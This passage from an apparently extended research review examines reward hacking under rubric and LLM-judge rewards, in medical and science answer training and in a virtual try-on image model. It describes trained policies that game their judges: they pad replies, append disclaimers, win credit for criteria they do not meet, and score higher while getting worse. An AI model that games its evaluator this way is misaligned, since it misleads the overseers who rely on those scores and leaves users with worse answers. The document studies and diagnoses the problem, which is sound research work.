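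Abahana also tested whether measurements from one checkpoint could predict which prompts would show reward hacking at the next. A simple statistical model used the earlier scores, the length and repetitiveness of the response, and the KL divergence. It caught 79% of the cases, but five out of six of its warnings were false. The same prompts could appear in both its training and test data, so it may do worse on new ones. With so many false warnings, the model could help a developer choose which responses to read first, but not decide when to stop training.

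## What goes wrong when quality is written out as a checklist?

A policy trained on a checklist can raise its score without writing better replies. The judge may mark criteria as met when they are not, or the replies may meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the checklist leaves out. A more accurate judge reduces the false credit, but it cannot supply the missing criteria.

Developers like checklists, or rubrics, because they can see why a reply scored well and adjust what training rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports suggesting that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all use rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation.

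### From criteria to a reward

The judge decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula combines the verdicts. Some criteria describe faults, so the general formula gives credit for avoiding them:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a user asks whether allergies can cause a cough and which medicines might help. Here are a three-criterion rubric and two possible replies:

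| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---:|---|---|
| States that allergies can cause a cough | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Names at least three suitable medicines | 3 | No, only one | Yes |
| Fault: recommends a medicine that does not exist | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **0.8** |

The short reply scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7 and the long one scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. The long reply scores higher despite the invented medicine because a weighted sum lets credit for one criterion offset failure on another.

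### False credit under a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. Most of their evidence comes from medicine and science. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models.

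For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the replies against the same rubrics but played no part in training. On the untrained model's replies, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

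To see how much of the policy's progress was false, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that had newly gained credit from the training judge:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If ten criteria of equal weight gain credit and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

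| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (gpt-oss-120b) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Under the weak judge, about two thirds of the medical policy's new credits were false by the end. The policy did improve at first, and the panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, but the score then levelled off and stood at 0.36 at step 450. This plateau may explain part of the rise in the exploitation rate, because false credits make up a larger share of new credits once real gains stop.

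Using a larger policy did not prevent exploitation. The medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training against the weak judge raised the score from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 19% of the gain. (The paper's text gives 25%, but the scores in its table work out to 19%.) With the strong judge, the score peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Even the policy trained against the weak judge ended above its starting score, but HealthBench is itself a rubric and can have the same faults as other rubrics.

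The decline can be much steeper. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B against the same weak judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. On a harder set of HealthBench questions, the score from the training judge rose to 72%, while the score from the reference judge peaked at 31% near step 240 and then fell by about 3 points. On research questions, the reference judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

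Mahmoud and colleagues checked all the judges, including the panel, against medical and science experts, who had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or unmet. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on the two kinds of label and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

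By this test the panel was no more accurate than the strong judge, so some of the credits it rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. Requiring all three models to reject a credit makes the panel less likely to reject a deserved one, but it doesn't remove errors the models share. The test also used replies from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to satisfy a judge. Still, the weak judge was only about 4 to 6 points less accurate than the strong one, yet it gave roughly seven times as many false credits during training. Here too, accuracy on ordinary replies poorly predicted how reliable a judge would be in training.

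### How the judge misreads a criterion

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described what had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. One criterion in the medical rubrics requires the reply to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, diluting the blood. The replies in the table are invented examples that a judge might wrongly accept.

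| Kind of error | Share | What the judge accepts | Example |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Only part of what the criterion requires | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | A claim that the judge inferred | "Pregnancy dilutes the blood." |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | A related idea or the right general topic | "The heart pumps more blood in pregnancy." |

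The judge's most common error within these groups, at 33% of all cases, was to accept one element when the criterion required two. It did this despite instructions to fail a criterion if any part was missing. Another error, inferring an unstated claim, let placeholders pass in the experiment on scientific ideas.

The mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are basic weaknesses of grading by rubric rather than of a particular model. That may be right, but both training judges come from OpenAI, and the same two OpenAI models described and sorted all the errors.

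### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. Their *self-internalisation gap* compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it. At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric along with the prompt and writes ten replies. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those same replies with the rubric and without it:

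gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same things without seeing the rubric as it would if it saw it. If the policy instead learns tricks that only fool the judge, the gap should stop closing.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of their peaks is better evidence, because two curves that both rise for most of training will correlate. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with a weak judge and policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points on the panel's 100-point scale. Stopping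 at the training judge's peak would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

The gap measures only progress towards meeting the rubric's criteria, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, although the policy's replies had become worse overall by then.

### Higher scores for worse replies

That decline appeared when Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare replies from the strong-judge medical policy with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel reached a clear majority both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these it chose the trained policy's reply with the rubric and the untrained model's without it.

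In the comparisons without a rubric, the panel rated each reply from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

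A stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points under the weak judge and about 1 point under the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points under the weak judge and about 0.3 under the strong one.

Even for the ratings without a rubric, the prompt told the panel to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate reply. Different instructions might have produced a different margin. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried two such prompts on a policy trained with a modified rubric reward. The policy beat the untrained model in 14% of comparisons under one prompt and 65% under the other. The 78.4% figure therefore shows a clear preference under one reasonable set of instructions, but it doesn't measure how much worse the replies were.

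Ryu and colleagues also repeated the basic experiment with the same policy and medical data but a newer training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy's replies in only 3.1% of comparisons on the medical test set and 7.1% on HealthBench. The average reply grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. When asked about coughs and allergies, the policy gave a reasonable answer, wished the user well and signed off as "Qwen". It then added a list of emergency symptoms, signed off again, and started a new answer that covered the same medicines.

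*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a different model, Qwen3-4B. Rubric training raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were never used in training. These criteria measure whether the reply gets the main decision right for the user. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that advice to seek care not be buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the replies, and it agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as the average physician did.

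The reversal is not universal. In the same study, rubric training improved creative and practical writing on almost every measure, though it is unclear why. On science questions, one judge preferred the trained policy's reply in 262 of 300 pairs, while another preferred the untrained model's in 151 and the trained policy's in 15. The trained policy's replies were more complete but less focused, and the judges apparently weighed those qualities differently.

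### Why the list rewards saying more

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to what the rubrics ask for. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. *Criteria of presence* reward a reply for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease, advice to see a doctor or plain language. These carried 90.2% of the weight. *Criteria of absence* penalise something undesirable, for instance by requiring that the answer contain no incorrect medical statements. They carried only 8.6%. (The remaining 1.1% fitted neither class.)

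The imbalance is understandable, because an author can list the facts a good answer should include but not every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or beside the point.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine each require the reply to include something, and the tenth requires it to contain no errors. An extra paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting one more of the nine and a 20% chance of containing an error. If the reply has no errors, the paragraph changes the expected reward by 0.03 − 0.02 = +0.01. If the reply already contains an error, it has already failed the tenth criterion, so another error doesn't lower the reward, and the paragraph adds 0.03 to the expected reward. Repetition and digression don't lower the reward in either case.

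Training changed the policy in the predicted direction. Over the strong-judge medical run, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can append to almost any medical answer. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Ryu and colleagues describe the problem in terms of recall, the weighted share of the rubric that a reply covers, and precision, the share of the reply's sentences that are both necessary and correct. A rubric reward depends only on recall. In their experiment, recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7% while precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%.

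A judge can give longer replies higher scores without preferring length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with rank correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for six judges. The judges gave credit for covering criteria, and the longer answers to a question usually covered more of them. But when one model wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, their average scores were almost identical, at 0.868 and 0.875.

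The rise in factual errors may also have a simple cause. Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts across eight checkpoints. When a reply met more criteria of presence, it also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of these criteria met (−0.01). The policy apparently made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, and the panel's scale for factual correctness counted mistakes.

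### Testing the explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that correlations like these don't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. They also ran each set-up only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides more direct evidence about the incentive. Its researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the rubric reward changed, on a scale of 100:

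| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---:|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

The paraphrase shows how much the reward changes when the substance stays the same. Dropping the key advice or recommending a needless test did not clearly change the reward more than paraphrasing did, while mentioning one more item raised it substantially. A policy could therefore leave out the main recommendation, name an extra condition and still get a higher reward.

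Adding weight to the criteria of absence did not fix the problem. When Ryu and colleagues tried it, the trained policy beat the untrained model in only 8.5% of comparisons on the medical test set and 6.3% on HealthBench, and its replies were as long as before. Extra weight doesn't create criteria for faults missing from the rubric, and once a reply has failed an error criterion, that criterion does nothing to discourage the next error.

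*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up the scores for individual criteria. The paper kept the wording of every criterion but grouped related ones, giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a group. After training, the model scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 when trained on the ordinary sum. It scored 36.7 when the judge read the whole list and gave a single score. Both changes stop the policy from earning credit for isolated, easy items. But the untrained model scored 54.1, so the changes recovered only about a third of the loss, and omissions in the rubrics may account for much of the rest.

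The same study argues that length is not the cause, because halving the limit on reply length made replies 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. That test is less decisive than it looks, because the shortened replies still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000 and long enough to bury the advice a worried parent needs.

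## Why did listing every defect destabilise training in the try-on experiment?

The judge did not list defects consistently. It sometimes listed no defects in a badly flawed picture and a dozen in a better one, so training reinforced the worse picture. The inconsistency looks more like noise than a weakness the policy had learned to exploit. The formula that turned lists into rewards may also have contributed to the instability. The evidence comes from only one training run per reward.

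Ikezogwo and colleagues published the experiment in March 2026 and revised the paper in July. They started with FLUX.1 Kontext, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, and taught it virtual try-on from existing photographs. From this baseline, they trained separate models for 60 GRPO steps each, with direct scoring, a rubric, explicit error counting (EEC) or implicit error counting (IEC) as the reward. GPT-5-mini was the judge throughout. Each model generated 12 images for every person-garment pair, and the update used only the four highest-reward and four lowest-reward images.

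The researchers chose difficult pairs, in which the new garment differed as much as possible from the clothes in the photograph. They kept 350 pairs for testing. Each pair has two versions, one showing the garment flat against a plain background and the other showing someone else wearing it.

GPT-5 then evaluated the trained models. The main measure, here called the *defect score*, adds 5 for each major defect and 1 for each minor one, so lower is better. It uses a list of defects shared between pictures, a method that a later section examines.

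| Training reward | Flat garments | Worn garments |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (baseline) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Direct scoring | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| EEC | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| IEC | 5.31 | 5.20 |

EEC did not improve the pictures of flat garments and made those of worn ones slightly worse. IEC did best on both, although its gain of 0.71 on flat garments amounts to less than one minor defect per picture.

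### What changed under EEC

EEC training improved some aspects of the pictures, though the overall score doesn't reflect this. The table shows GPT-5's scores for the five aspects, where higher is better.

| Aspect | Flat: baseline | Flat: EEC | Flat: IEC | Worn: baseline | Worn: EEC | Worn: IEC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Garment transfer | 0.793 | 0.846 | 0.873 | 0.835 | 0.856 | 0.882 |
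| Colour, pattern and texture | 0.815 | 0.849 | 0.886 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Realism | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.803 | 0.754 | 0.739 | 0.803 |
| Lighting | 0.760 | 0.709 | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.796 |
| Person and background | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.933 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.910 |

On flat garments, EEC raised the garment transfer score by 0.053 and lowered the lighting score by 0.051. Lighting got worse for every type of garment in both versions of the test. The policy was therefore learning something from the lists, but it improved one aspect of the images while making another worse.

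The results by type of garment raise a problem with the overall scores. The test set has 79 tops, 122 lower-body garments and 149 dresses, so dresses make up 43% of it. Yet the overall defect scores are almost the same as those for dresses alone, and they fit an average in which dresses have more than 90% of the weight. Ikezogwo and colleagues do not explain this. Weighting their results by the stated number of pairs gives different averages:

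| Training reward | Flat garments | Worn garments |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (baseline) | 5.73 | 5.60 |
| Direct scoring | 5.20 | 5.32 |
| Rubric | 5.38 | 5.62 |
| EEC | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| IEC | 5.02 | 5.47 |

EEC is still the worst on flat garments, but on worn ones it now matches IEC and beats the baseline. It does better than IEC on worn tops (4.98 against 5.08) and much better on worn lower-body garments (5.41 against 6.07). EEC therefore clearly fails only on flat garments and dresses.

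### How the two methods turn defects into rewards

Under EEC, the judge lists the defects in each aspect and gives each a weight. The main text of the paper defines the reward for an aspect as

aspect reward = g(sum of the weights of the listed defects)

where g is a function that falls as the sum rises. Under IEC, the judge supplies the five aspect scores itself, and the reward is their average.

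The judge's instructions make IEC more like direct scoring than its name suggests. The IEC prompt tells the judge to count defects without reporting the counts, then describes what each score range means, using nearly the same ranges as the direct-scoring prompt. The direct-scoring prompt also asks for the five aspect scores, although training used only the overall score. The EEC prompt has no score ranges and asks for no scores.

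IEC also makes the judge list defects, but only after scoring, so the list doesn't affect the reward. EEC and IEC therefore differ in at least three ways: the scoring bands, the formula, and whether the list determines the reward. The experiment shows that this version of EEC worked badly, but not that listing was the reason. A fairer test would have the judge list defects first and then score each aspect using IEC's bands.

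The appendix gives a different formula for EEC. It has a serious flaw, because an extra minor defect can raise the reward. The formula averages the weights of the defects in each aspect, averages the results over the five aspects, and subtracts that average from 1. Suppose a picture's only defect is a missing sleeve with a weight of 1. The average for garment transfer is 1, and the reward is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. If the picture also has a slightly crooked collar with a weight of 0.1, the garment transfer average falls to 0.55 and the reward rises to 0.89. Two more defects of weight 0.1 in the same aspect would raise it to about 0.94.

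A policy trained on that formula could increase its reward by adding trivial defects to a badly flawed picture. The sum in the main text prevents this because each new defect can only lower the reward.

### A perfect score for a dress without sleeves

One published training group, for the brown tulle dress, suggests that the researchers did not use the average. In that group, the judge found no defects in a picture without sleeves. The advantages below are calculated as if the eight published pictures were the whole group, and the counts for C, D and E are worked out from their rewards.

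| Picture | Defects listed | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after calibration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | +1.29 | +1.27 |
| B | 2 | 0.874 | +0.95 | +0.97 |
| C | 3 | 0.811 | +0.78 | +0.80 |
| D | 3 | 0.811 | +0.78 | +0.80 |
| E | 11 | 0.308 | −0.57 | −0.63 |
| F | 11 | 0.308 | −0.57 | −0.63 |
| G | 15 | 0.057 | −1.25 | −1.24 |
| H | 17 | 0.000 | −1.41 | −1.35 |

Picture A has no sleeves. Picture B has them, but the judge noted a flattened skirt and a visible seam at the waist, so the update pushes the policy harder towards A than towards B. The researchers inspected the pictures and found F among the best in the group, yet the judge listed 11 defects in it, so the update pushes the policy away from it.

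The reward depended on the total number of defects. All eight rewards fit the formula 1 − (number of defects / 15.9), with a minimum of zero. The 15.9 is probably the 95th percentile of the defect counts for all 12 pictures, which it matches exactly if the two highest counts were 15 and 17.

The rule also implies that every defect lowered the reward by the same amount. The judge was prompted to give serious defects weights close to 1 and trivial ones weights close to 0, but the published rewards show no effect of these weights. B lost 0.063 for the flattened skirt and another 0.063 for the seam.

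A more consistent judge would not solve the problem this creates. If the judge had noticed the missing sleeves and listed them as one defect, A would still have received 0.937, more than B. With a weight of 5, which the defect score gives to major defects, A's reward would have been 0.686, less than B's. In this group, the formula would therefore have produced the rank inversion even without the judge's failure to notice the sleeves, which Ikezogwo and colleagues blame for it.

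Even a fairly careful judge would often overlook an important defect in a group of this size. Suppose four of eight pictures lack sleeves, and the judge misses the omission a quarter of the time, independently for each picture. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If a picture whose missing sleeves go unnoticed has few other defects, it may well get the highest advantage in the group.

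### Why calibration did not correct the order

The researchers applied *group calibration* to rewards that came from error counting, because the judge's scale varied from one prompt to another. Calibration first measures how far each reward is from the group's median, and then maps the result onto an S-shaped curve:

z = (reward − median) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

calibrated reward = 0.05 + 0.95 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

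MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the rewards from their median. (The formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

For the tulle dress, the median is 0.560 and the MAD is 0.283. A has a z of 1.05 and a calibrated reward of 0.754, and B has a z of 0.75 and a calibrated reward of 0.695. A, the sleeveless picture, still scores higher because the formula always gives a higher result for a higher reward, and no calibration with that property can undo a rank inversion.

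Calibration hardly changes the advantages either, as the table shows, because GRPO's advantage formula already cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. The only part of calibration that still affects the advantages is its curve, which pulls extreme rewards closer to the rest.

Calibration's benefit for IEC was correspondingly small. It lowered the defect score on worn garments from 5.26 to 5.20, but lighting, preservation of the person and background, and the rubric score were slightly better without it. Even uncalibrated, IEC had a lower defect score than direct scoring or the rubric, although the paper's abstract describes calibration as necessary for a reliable reward.

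Calibration also makes the reward curves a poor measure of progress. A picture at its group's median always gets 0.525, however good or bad the group is. Ikezogwo and colleagues treat IEC's smooth rise of 0.018 as a sign of stable improvement and EEC's early fall as a sign of instability. The curves can't support either conclusion, because calibrated rewards mainly reflect how the rewards are spread within each group. The evidence against EEC has to come from the reference judge's scores and the lists themselves.

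### How much the lists varied

The researchers examined 216 pictures from steps 36 to 44 of the EEC run and the same number from the IEC run. Under EEC, the judge listed no defects in 24.5% of the pictures and as many as 26 in others. Under IEC, it listed between 1 and 10 defects per picture, with a median of 5.

They call this direct evidence of EEC's inconsistency, but the pictures came from two different policies, so some of the difference may be real. Measuring consistency requires having the judge examine the same picture twice, and the paper reports no such test.

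A judge can produce a narrow range of counts and still be useless, for example by listing five defects in every picture. The IEC judge listed between 0.4 and 1.6 defects per aspect on average, so it may simply have tended to list about one for each aspect, regardless of the picture.

The tulle dress is better evidence for IEC. The IEC judge gave all four pictures with sleeves higher rewards (0.68 to 0.85) than the four without (0.20 to 0.37). This order is correct, but the wide gap between the two sets means less than it seems, because these rewards appear to be calibrated. The two middle rewards average exactly 0.525, while the EEC rewards of 1.000 and 0.000 can only be uncalibrated. However, this is a single group, and the paper doesn't say whether the two judges scored the same eight pictures.

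### The exploits under each reward

Ikezogwo and colleagues looked through the outputs for signs of reward hacking and found a different pattern under each reward.

The policy trained on the rubric blurred fabrics and faded their patterns. The researchers suggest that a smooth surface passes more yes-or-no criteria because it has fewer visible mistakes in the pattern. In the group of tulle dress pictures scored with the rubric, the two highest rewards, 0.855 and 0.842, went to pictures with a misplaced neckline and errors in the detail at the chest. A picture that preserved the dress better got only 0.329.

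They explain this ranking by saying that 19 of the 37 criteria were generic checks for faults such as duplicated limbs, and that every picture passed these checks, which inflated the scores. That doesn't fit the paper's formula, which treats such checks as *pitfalls* with negative weights, so failing one lowers the reward but passing one adds nothing. Passing them could inflate the score only if the judge gave some of them positive weights by mistake.

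Noise may also have weakened the rubric reward. When GPT-5 graded the final models with rubrics, the policy trained on rubrics scored 0.826 on flat garments, below the policies trained by direct scoring (0.854) and IEC (0.875). A policy that had mainly learned to satisfy rubrics should have scored higher here, unless the exploits it learned worked only on the smaller judge.

Researchers have nevertheless kept using rubrics for try-on. *Oxygen-TryOn* (2026) describes a later system whose reward combines a rubric-guided judge with a reward model trained on preferences between try-on pictures.

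Direct scoring led to the saturated colours and strong contrast described earlier. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *TryOnReward*. When they trained a try-on model with a single overall score as the reward, it increasingly produced attractive pictures with the wrong garment details or a changed face, while the reward kept rising. This is a clearer case of exploitation than anything seen under EEC.

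Under IEC, the policy sometimes changed the background behind the person to resemble the one in the garment photograph. The IEC judge scores this fault as one aspect, but the reward is an average, so gains on other aspects can offset the loss. If altering the background lowers that aspect's score by 0.20 and raises three others by 0.10 each, the reward rises by 0.02.

The person-and-background aspect also had little influence on which pictures training favoured. Its scores varied less within a group than those of any other aspect, with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for garment transfer. IEC averages the aspects before GRPO compares the pictures, so an aspect whose scores vary little rarely decides the ranking. The judge's notes on this aspect mentioned changes to the pose or limbs (38%) and to the face (30%) more often than changes to the background (25%).

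The researchers list EEC's instability among the hacking modes but describe no particular trick. A policy trained on inconsistent rewards isn't hacking in the sense used here, because it has found no reliable way to raise its score.

### The decline after step 40

The policy trained on IEC also got worse late in training. On flat garments, its defect score fell from 6.02 to 4.80 by step 40, then rose to 5.31 by step 60, losing 42% of the improvement. The score of the policy trained on the rubric rose from 5.06 to 5.60 between steps 40 and 60, losing 56% of its improvement.

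The researchers compare this with the over-optimisation others have seen in image training, but here the IEC judge's own scores also fell. Scores for all five aspects peaked near step 40, and by step 60 realism was back at its starting level and lighting was slightly below its own. When scores from both the training judge and the reference judge fall, the cause is more likely to be the optimisation than the judge, as in the cases Abahana calls optimisation collapse. Stopping earlier or taking smaller steps might have helped more than a better reward.

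The size of the decline differs between the two judges. GPT-5 still scored the final IEC model well above the baseline in realism. The training scores are also less reliable than the final evaluation, because they came from only 24 pictures per step, of different people and garments each time.

The rubric reward fell further when the researchers let that run continue to about step 100. The judge failed pictures on 3% of the criteria at step 40, 15% at step 60 and 19% at the end. Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge was giving different verdicts on pictures of similar quality. But the reference judge also found more defects at step 60 than at step 40, so a simpler explanation may be that the pictures got worse. Rescoring saved pictures from both steps with the same judge would settle the question.

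### Was it noise or exploitation?

Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy can learn to trigger a judge's systematic errors but not its random ones.

For a judge that only passes or fails a response, theory makes a definite prediction about random errors. The signal depends on

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A judge that passes 30% of bad responses and fails 20% of good ones has a J of 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under GRPO, a judge's errors slow training but don't change its direction as long as J is above zero. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero, where the judge is worse than chance, training moves in the wrong direction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds that if training also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, random errors can lower the policy's final quality as well as slow its training.

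The formula doesn't apply exactly because EEC gives graded rewards, but it still suggests that random errors should shrink the gains in every aspect without reversing any. Lighting got worse, which doesn't fit this.

One explanation is that the policy drifted towards worse lighting by chance, since the run used about 1,440 pictures in 180 groups, which may be too few for random errors to cancel out. The consistent fall across garment types doesn't rule out chance, because all the pictures came from the same trained model.

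The other explanation is that some of the errors were systematic. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the noise from model-based judges is neither uniform nor independent. If the judge tended to split a problem with the garment into several entries but covered poor lighting in one, a reward based on the number of entries would be biased towards the garment over lighting, even if no single list looked wrong.

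Errors on individual pictures also do more harm than their frequency suggests. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than 2. A likely reason is that many groups contain only good or only bad responses. Reversing every verdict in such a group leaves the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from it. Reversing one verdict in a group of eight bad responses gives that response an advantage of +2.65. The oversight that gave the sleeveless dress a perfect score was an error on an individual picture.

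The strongest sign that the policy was not exploiting the judge is that the share of pictures with no listed defects rose only temporarily. It was 12% to 16% early in training, 24.5% around step 40 and 14.2% by step 60. A successful exploit normally spreads, as the two-word heading did when it took over the outputs of Zhao and colleagues' policy. The rise might reflect better pictures, a short-lived exploit or chance. A reference score for EEC at step 40 would help to tell these apart, but the paper doesn't give one.

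Several further tests could distinguish the two explanations:

| Test | Result if noise is the cause | Result if exploitation is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Have the judge list the defects in one picture several times | The lists differ | The judge misses the same defect each time |
| Train on the average count from several lists | Quality improves | The failure remains |
| Repeat the training with different random seeds | Different aspects get worse | The same aspects get worse |
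| Compare the uncalibrated reward with the reference score | Neither rises much | The reward rises and the reference score falls |

The first test is the easiest to run because it needs only saved pictures and more calls to the judge. Su ruled out noise by running it on GPT-4o, which gave the same grades almost every time. A bias in the formula, such as counting a missing sleeve and a visible seam equally, would also remain after averaging, so a failure that persists in the second test wouldn't prove that the policy had found an exploit.

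### Gaps in the evidence against EEC

The paper reports one training run for each reward. Its results are averaged over two evaluation runs, which don't measure how much a second trained model would differ from the first. On worn garments, EEC's defect score was 0.23 worse than the baseline's. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations over the 350 test pairs, that difference is about two standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs.

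The paper is also inconsistent about two training settings. The table of settings gives the KL penalty a weight of 0.1, but another part of the appendix states that the researchers used no KL penalty. This matters for EEC because, without a penalty, nothing pulls the policy back after a series of misleading updates. The paper also gives both 30% and 50% as the share of image-generation steps that the updates used.

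The researchers reported no EEC results for the checks that did not depend on GPT-5. In one of these checks, they compared the pictures with real photographs of the same people wearing the same garments, and IEC did better than the baseline on all eight measures.

In the other check, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored the pictures of worn garments, and IEC again did better than direct scoring and the rubric. The text gives defect scores from 5.09 to 5.91 for four trained models, but the table lists only three, the lowest at 5.38. The missing model, which scored 5.09, could be uncalibrated IEC or EEC. If it was EEC, it got the best score of the four from this judge.

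Qwen's verdict may be unreliable in any case. Li and colleagues had people compare thousands of pairs of try-on pictures, then tested whether various models agreed with them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the previous version of this judge, agreed with people on only 50% of pairs with flat garments and 61% of pairs with worn ones. The newer version may be better, but until people have compared the trained models' pictures, agreement between two automated judges is weak evidence for a ranking of rewards. Ikezogwo and colleagues leave a large human study to future work.

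## Has scoring by itemised errors worked elsewhere?

Training on itemised scores has worked better than training on one overall score in experiments on medical advice, instruction following and image captions. Translation systems also train on marked errors, though the comparisons there are less direct. In most of these cases, the judge worked from a prewritten list, a reference answer or an outside source of facts. The try-on judge had to write its own list of defects for every picture. That may be why explicit error counting (EEC) failed, but no experiment has isolated this difference.

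### Adding up a rubric or scoring it as a whole

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of turning the same rubric into a reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model had written a rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer.

In one version, the judge marked each criterion as met or unmet and a formula added up the weights. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. The table shows the results on HealthBench and on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

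| Training reward | HealthBench | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| One score, no rubric | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| One score, comparing with the reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 |
| Rubric by o3-mini, added up | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Rubric by o3-mini, one score | 0.311 | 0.386 |
| Rubric by GPT-4o, added up | 0.298 | 0.303 |
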